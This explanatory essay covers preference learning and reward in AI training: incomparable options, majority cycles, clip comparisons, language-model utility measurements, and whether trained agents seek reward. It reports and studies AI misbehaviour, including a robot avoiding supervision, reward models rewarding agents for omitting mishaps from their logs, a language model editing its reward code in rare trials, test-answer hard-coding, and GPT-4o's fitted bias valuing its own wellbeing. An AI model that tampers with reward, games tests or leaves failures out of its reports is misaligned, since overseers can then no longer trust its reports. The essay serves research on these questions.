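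They also show how a robot could learn both utilities. In a simulation, the chooser could select both options when neither was better on both counts. From 100 such choices among 60 options, a learning algorithm recovered the two utility functions, up to changes that preserve how each function ranks the options. Nobody has yet shown that this works as well with human raters.

The argument does not establish that safety always requires incomplete preferences. The robot in the example avoids supervision partly because it is certain of its utility function. By the same paper's results, a robot can still have reason to defer if it assumes a single utility function but is unsure which one is correct.

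A robot facing incomparable options must still choose an action. Benavoli and colleagues say that it remains undecided and takes no action, but doing nothing is itself one of the robot's options in their game, and it leaves the plant dry if nobody else waters it. The robot therefore needs a further rule for choosing when no option is best. This does not justify forcing the raters to choose, because a robot with a record of the incomparability can ask the owner or offer her both methods, while one with only a reward gap of 0.5 has no sign that there is anything to ask about.

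### Majorities that form a cycle

Pooled choices can form a cycle even if every rater has complete and transitive preferences. Suppose three people rank three ways of watering the plant:

- The owner ranks the can first, then the hose, then the spray.
- Her housemate ranks the hose first, then the spray, then the can.
- Their guest ranks the spray first, then the can, then the hose.

Two of the three prefer the can to the hose, two prefer the hose to the spray, and two prefer the spray to the can. This is the Condorcet paradox. A fitted reward function gives all three methods the same reward, as if nobody had a preference.

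A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by a majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when there is no such winner, the majority preferences must contain a cycle. A cycle can also exist when there is a winner, because a fourth option could beat all three options in a cycle.

Even without a cycle, a fitted reward can rank the options differently from the majority. Suppose 51 raters rank the can first, then the hose, then the spray, and 49 rank the hose first, then the spray, then the can. The can beats each alternative by 51 to 49. But if raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the methods by their average share of wins, which puts the hose (74.5%) above the can (51%). This may be the better result, since 49 raters rank the can last and nobody ranks the hose last, but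 developers who fit a reward function have still chosen one voting rule over another.

Pairwise choices also don't show what kinds of raters there are. Suppose that in one population, half the raters rank the can first, the hose second and the spray third, while the other half have the reverse order. In a second population, half rank the hose first, the can second and the spray third, and the others reverse that. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish them, even though everyone's second choice is the hose in the first and the can in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues, who show that developers need rankings of three or more answers to identify the types of raters.

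### Clips that stop partway

Raters who train robots often compare short clips of behaviour. According to Marklund and Van Roy, Christiano and colleagues popularised the usual approach in 2017, which adds up the rewards within each clip and applies the logistic function to the difference between the totals. This ignores what the rater expects to happen after the clips end.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each step and +10 for watering the plant. In one clip, it waits by the door for a step. In the other, it fetches the can and carries it to the pot.

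| Clip | Reward within the clip | Expected reward afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits by the door | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| Carries the can to the pot | −2 | 9 | 7 |

An owner who thinks ahead chooses the second clip 73% of the time. If developers assume that she judged only the reward within the clip, they have to conclude that she values fetching and carrying the can for their own sake. A robot trained on that reward might keep carrying the can without watering anything. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the rewards Christiano and colleagues learned reflected anticipated rewards, which suggests that real raters look ahead.

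Knox and colleagues proposed in 2024 to score clips by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Waiting has a regret of 1 here, and fetching and carrying the can has none, so regret also predicts 73%. But the method relies on the rater having correct beliefs. If the owner thinks there is a shortcut through the cellar, but the door is locked, she will favour clips of the robot heading there. A robot that knows about the lock, and assumes that she does too, will infer that she wants it to stand at the cellar door.

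Marklund and Van Roy instead add the rater's estimate of future reward to the reward within the clip. They fit both the reward function and the estimate, without assuming that the estimate is accurate. The owner's mistake about the cellar then becomes part of the estimate, and the reward function still concerns watering.

The test used a five-by-five grid and two simulated raters with the same goal, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the shared reward function from either rater's choices between clips of length three, to within a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took about 15,000 comparisons between clips that ended in different places. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because their estimated future rewards were then equal and cancelled out. However, the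 simulated raters chose exactly as the method assumes, and people may not.

### Judging from a transcript

Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened, for example when they read an AI agent's summary of its work without checking the work itself.

Suppose the owner compares written logs of the robot's mornings. A watered plant is worth 10 to her with a dry carpet and 6 with a wet one. If a log has no entry about the carpet, she thinks it is 90% likely to be dry, so the log is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. A log that records a spill is worth 6. With a gap of 3.6, she chooses the log with no carpet entry 97% of the time, and a reward model fitted to her choices gives the robot 3.6 more for leaving out a spill than for recording it.

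This incentive remains even when her beliefs are accurate. If she learns that the robot spills on 20% of mornings and never reports it, a silent log is still worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2.

The robot may also go to unnecessary trouble to reassure her. Suppose the delay from photographing a dry carpet makes her worse off by 0.2. A log with the photograph is worth 9.8 to her, compared with 9.6 for a silent one, so the robot gains by taking the picture. But the carpet is dry with or without the photograph, so she would have been better off without the delay.

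Comparing more logs of the same kind cannot correct these errors, because a log that doesn't record the carpet's condition looks the same whether the carpet is wet or dry. The developers need other evidence, such as inspections of the carpet on some mornings.

### Learning without a single reward

Some researchers replace the single reward with a model that can represent cycles. In a general preference model, each answer has a vector instead of a number. With two-dimensional vectors, the score for x against y is

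s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁,

and the probability of choosing x is σ(s(x, y)). If we place the can, the hose and the spray at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 gives the two-thirds majorities of the three people in the household.

This model has trouble with an answer that beats everything in a cycle. In two dimensions, the three methods in the cycle would all have to lie within the half-circle on one side of that answer, but they must be spread around the whole circle to form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every cycle. Its hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary reward gap, r(x) − r(y), to the score. The paper compares the three models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can identify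 good answers among several. The table shows the best accuracy of each type, in per cent.

| Preference model | Average, Gemma-2B | Average, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions with several correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 | 73.53 |
| General | 56.40 | 70.08 | 73.53 |
| Hybrid | 57.63 | 70.95 | 74.51 |

The hybrid model gains only about a point. A test with correct and incorrect answers leaves little room for cycles, so the small gain does not show that they are rare. In a set of artificial data, one answer beat three others, which formed a cycle among themselves. The hybrid model learned both patterns, but the two-dimensional general model never learned the cycle.

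Without a single reward to maximise, developers need another goal for the language model. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that raters prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the solution as a policy that no other policy can consistently beat. This policy picks each method a third of the time for the household's cycle, and always picks the can when the raters split 51 to 49.

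For the incomparable methods, any mixture of Y and the improved X is a solution, but no solution includes the original X. The solutions therefore use the same methods that the owner's incomplete preferences permit. This match would fail if even 51% of raters happened to choose Y over the improved X, because no solution would then include the improved X.

Huang and colleagues trained language models in this way, using Gemma-2B for the preference model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the language model trained with the hybrid preferences had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the general model. The comparison also reflects a new training schedule that only the hybrid version used, and the judge was another language model.

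Another approach keeps ordinary reward functions but uses several. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) study language models' own choices, which are often intransitive. They explain these choices with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own consistent ordering, and warn that a single function may average over orderings that different users would endorse.

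A mixture of this kind can reproduce the household's cycle, with one ordering for each person. But each ordering is complete, so under the mixture an even split between X and Y means that raters disagree or change their minds. Benavoli and colleagues' algorithm instead learns two utilities for one person at one time, and together they leave X and Y unranked. To tell which description is right, developers would have to let raters say that they cannot choose.

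## Is the reward an agent was trained on its utility function?

The reward a designer uses to train an agent is not necessarily the agent's utility function. Reward changes how the agent behaves, but the trained agent may pursue something other than reward, or nothing at all. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce agents that seek reward itself, and few experiments test this directly. Language models make fairly consistent choices between outcomes, but in the most direct test so far, offering them outcomes they preferred did not improve their work.

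### Three separate claims

Someone who says that a trained agent "maximises reward" may mean any of three things:

- A reward shaped the agent's behaviour during training.
- Some utility function describes the agent's choices.
- The agent represents a goal internally and plans how to achieve it.

Each claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose an owner has three robots that can water a plant with a watering can, a hose or a spray.

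The first robot learned from rewards in three rooms, each with two of the three methods in reach. It formed the habit of choosing the can over the hose in one room, the hose over the spray in another, and the spray over the can in the third. It makes no plans, and no utility function over the three methods assigns the higher number to its choice in every room.

The second robot follows a list its designer wrote by hand, with the can first, then the hose, then the spray. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe its choices, but it has never received a reward and stores no goal.

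The third robot is also untrained. Its program compares the results of two methods on plant health, carpet dryness and speed, and picks the result that is better on two of the three. It then searches for actions that lead to that result. If the scores, in that order, are (3, 2, 1) for the can, (2, 1, 3) for the hose and (1, 3, 2) for the spray, the robot chooses the can over the hose, the hose over the spray and the spray over the can, which is the same cycle as the first robot's. It plans for a goal every morning, but no utility function over the methods describes its choices.

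### What reward does in training

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, shows how reward changes a policy. Suppose the robot pours with probability σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function and θ is a number it stores, and otherwise stands still. Each time it pours and gets a reward of R, the method adds

α × R × (1 − σ(θ))

to θ, where α sets the size of the changes. If θ starts at 0, the robot pours half the time. With α at 0.1 and R at 10, one rewarded pour raises θ to 0.5 and the chance of pouring to 62%. After many more, the robot almost always pours. The owner can then end the training and stop giving rewards, and the robot will keep pouring, because its choices depend only on θ.

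Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it is optimising for. People can optimise a bottle cap for its purpose, but the cap has no goals. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but most people do not pursue reproduction for its own sake. If they did, many more would donate eggs and sperm. Mikulik argues that a trained policy may likewise have its own goal, only indirectly linked to the reward.

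In Mikulik's example, an agent gets a reward for reaching the exit of a maze, which is always a red door in training. The designer then tests it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might still find the exit, or it might walk into walls. It might also go straight to a red object every time, in which case it has kept its skills but pursues the wrong thing. "Go to the door" and "go to red things" earn the same reward in training, so the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns.

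This was a thought experiment, but trained agents have since behaved this way. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that training will probably not produce such agents.

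Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it won't necessarily want to press it, because it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. A robot that cares about rubbish may even have a reason not to press it, since it can foresee that doing so would train it to keep pressing the button and leave rubbish on the floor.

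Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the highest return. But they rely on conditions such as the agent trying every action, and Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

Turner also claims that reward does not express how good an outcome is. On this view, a designer should choose rewards for their effect on the agent. The DReST reward in the shutdown experiments is an example. Its designers don't value an even mix of run lengths for its own sake, but reward it because doing so trains the agent to choose between lengths at random. Researchers who model people and animals face a similar tension. In slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx asks how one quantity could be both simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal and what an agent fundamentally values.

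The main counterargument is that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward, such as wet soil. This reply is weaker when reward and wet soil don't always occur together during training. Suppose the owner's reward of 10 depends on a moisture meter, and on 5% of mornings the meter responds only if the robot wets the probe directly. A robot that aims for wet soil earns 9.5 on average, while one that aims for a high reading earns 10, so further training favours the second. If the robot trains on many tasks, each with its own flawed measure, reward may be the only thing the tasks have in common. Turner accepts that, for this reason, training on a broad range of tasks could reinforce thinking about reward.

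The answer also depends on the learning method. Turner's essay concerns methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly. Agents that plan with a model, such as *AlphaZero*-style programs, pursue predicted reward by design if they choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even a method like REINFORCE could produce a network that has learned to plan for reward. Language models learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

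Cheating on tests is weak evidence about whether a model seeks reward. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program, instead of solving the problem, may be seeking reward, or it may have learned to make tests pass without seeking the reward that follows. In a more direct test in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a language model on tasks where it could cheat in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its reward. The model edited the code in fewer than 1 in 500 trials. This suggests that it had no strong drive to raise its reward by any means, though it could have been seeking reward in less drastic ways.

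A better test would change the value of the task and the reward separately. Abel and Ho describe a method from animal research called reward devaluation, in which a researcher removes what made an action worthwhile, for example by moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, it was acting on a goal, and if it keeps going, it was probably acting from habit. For the robot, two such tests would separate three explanations of why it pours:

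| Why the robot pours | Plastic plant, pouring still earns reward | Living plant, reward switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | keeps pouring | keeps pouring |
| It wants a healthy plant | stops | keeps pouring |
| It wants reward | keeps pouring | stops |

The robot has to know about each change for these predictions to hold, and the owner has to prevent further training during the test.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

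An agent can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms without having a goal in any ordinary sense. Rohin Shah's argument for this is that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories. For any policy that does not choose at random, we can construct one:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy would choose at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy always gives a utility of 1, whatever the environment does, so no other policy can do better. A robot that only twitches its arm therefore maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories containing exactly those twitches. (For a random policy, a function that gives every history the same number is enough.)

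Money pumps don't rule out agents whose utility functions rank whole histories. Suppose a robot swaps a can for a hose, the hose for a spray and the spray for the can, and pays a coin each time. Its utility function can rank this history above all others, so the robot is no worse off by its own preferences. The function is useless for prediction, because writing it down requires knowing what the robot would do after every history.

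The claim has more content if utility may depend only on the final state. Suppose the final state consists of the robot's equipment and its coins, and that more coins are better when the equipment is the same. On three separate mornings, the robot starts with 3 coins and pays one of them to swap the can for the hose, the hose for the spray, or the spray for the can. If it maximises utility, then

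- u(hose, 2) ≥ u(can, 3),
- u(spray, 2) ≥ u(hose, 3),
- u(can, 2) ≥ u(spray, 3).

Because 3 coins are better than 2, we also have u(can, 3) > u(can, 2). Following the inequalities from there gives

u(can, 2) ≥ u(spray, 3) > u(spray, 2) ≥ u(hose, 3) > u(hose, 2) ≥ u(can, 3),

which is a contradiction. No utility function of this kind describes the robot. The assumption about coins is necessary, because otherwise a function that gave every final state the same number would fit.

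A utility function over final states also lets us predict what the robot will do in new situations. If its utility function favors wet soil and someone blocks its usual route, the robot should look for another way to the plant. A robot that has only learned to turn left and pour will instead pour the water on the floor.

If rewards may depend on actions, requiring utility to be a sum of Markov rewards doesn't rule out any policy that depends only on the state. Every such policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for all other actions. Requiring utility to depend only on the final state is stricter, but it also excludes reasonable goals, such as never spraying pesticide during the morning.

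The axioms don't tell us which restriction applies to a given agent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah. By goal-directed behaviour, she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One reason to expect such behaviour is that developers usually grade AI systems on results, so training would tend to eliminate a robot that paid to go round in circles. This is a good reason to expect preferences about outcomes, but it depends on facts about training that the theorem doesn't include.

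### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can also ask language models to choose between outcomes and check whether a utility function fits the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

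They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random number with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so the researchers did not ask about all of them. They concentrated on pairs with similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons.

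Larger models looked more coherent in several ways:

- As a proxy for completeness, the researchers used the average confidence of a model's choices, which rose with size.
- To test transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. For the largest models this was less than 1% of the time. Coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time.
- The fitted utilities predicted a larger share of the choices they had held back for testing.
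- The utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

The largest models also chose their highest-utility option in more than 60% of free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Another test used 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states and two final states. In larger models, the utility of a starting state was closer to the average utility of the final states, weighted by how likely each was to follow.

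Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They reached these figures by fitting the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country and finding the numbers of lives with equal utility. This method can turn a modest difference in utility into a large exchange rate. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 in b gives a rate of ten to one. The result is evidence of a consistent bias in GPT-4o's choices, but the exact rate depends on the fitted curve.

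### Wording, order and forced choices

A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time once the researchers combined both orders, so it would look indifferent between all 500 outcomes. The combined figure cannot distinguish indifference from a bias towards one position. It also cannot detect incomparable outcomes, because the model has to pick one. The greater confidence of larger models may partly mean that the order of the options affects them less. Researchers would need something like the small-improvement test to show that these models' preferences are complete.

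*Style over Story* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which small changes in wording or order altered language models' answers. Its own study of preferences about stories shuffled 200 options between runs and used five versions of the instructions.

Mazeika and colleagues checked for such effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated, so the overall ranking probably doesn't depend on one wording. But the outcomes range from an asteroid disaster to a gift of $500,000, and a correlation across such a wide range can stay high even if many comparisons between similarly valued outcomes change.

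*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a way to test finer comparisons. For each outcome, a language model identifies a property that makes it more or less worth choosing, then writes versions that weaken or strengthen that property in steps. This gives a ladder of seven versions, which form 21 pairs. Another language model compares each pair in both orders and judges whether the higher version is a clear improvement. For 146 ladders, this took 6,132 questions. A model with coherent preferences should choose the higher version in each pair. Unrelated outcomes can't be checked this way because nobody knows in advance which should rank higher.

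A model whose own choices are consistent may still report someone else's preferences inconsistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines language models that read a person's description of what she wants and then value items in dollars on her behalf. It tests whether the average judgements fit a single utility function in which money adds to the value of an item. Under such a function, if a can is worth $30 and a hose $20, the can should be as good as the hose plus $10. Even if the judgements passed this test, the values could still be wrong for her.

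### Do measured preferences affect behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the measurements on seven newer models, using four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was political policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome, so the finding that a utility function fits such choices holds up well.

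They then tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

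The high-utility entry won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. It did not win reliably for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. To check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice, Zhou and Ackerman also made other changes to the prompt:

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of entries preferred |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
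| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort improved the work reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the tasks left room for improvement. The models did poorer work when the sponsor would fund harmful outcomes, which shows that they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. However, the researchers chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the poorer work may reflect that training rather than each model's own ranking.

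The experiment does not show that language models have no goals, because a model that recognised the competition as imaginary would have no reason to work harder for the promised outcome, whatever it preferred. Preferences may also affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A utility function fitted to a model's choices between listed outcomes can therefore predict further choices of the same kind, but researchers have to test separately whether it predicts anything else.
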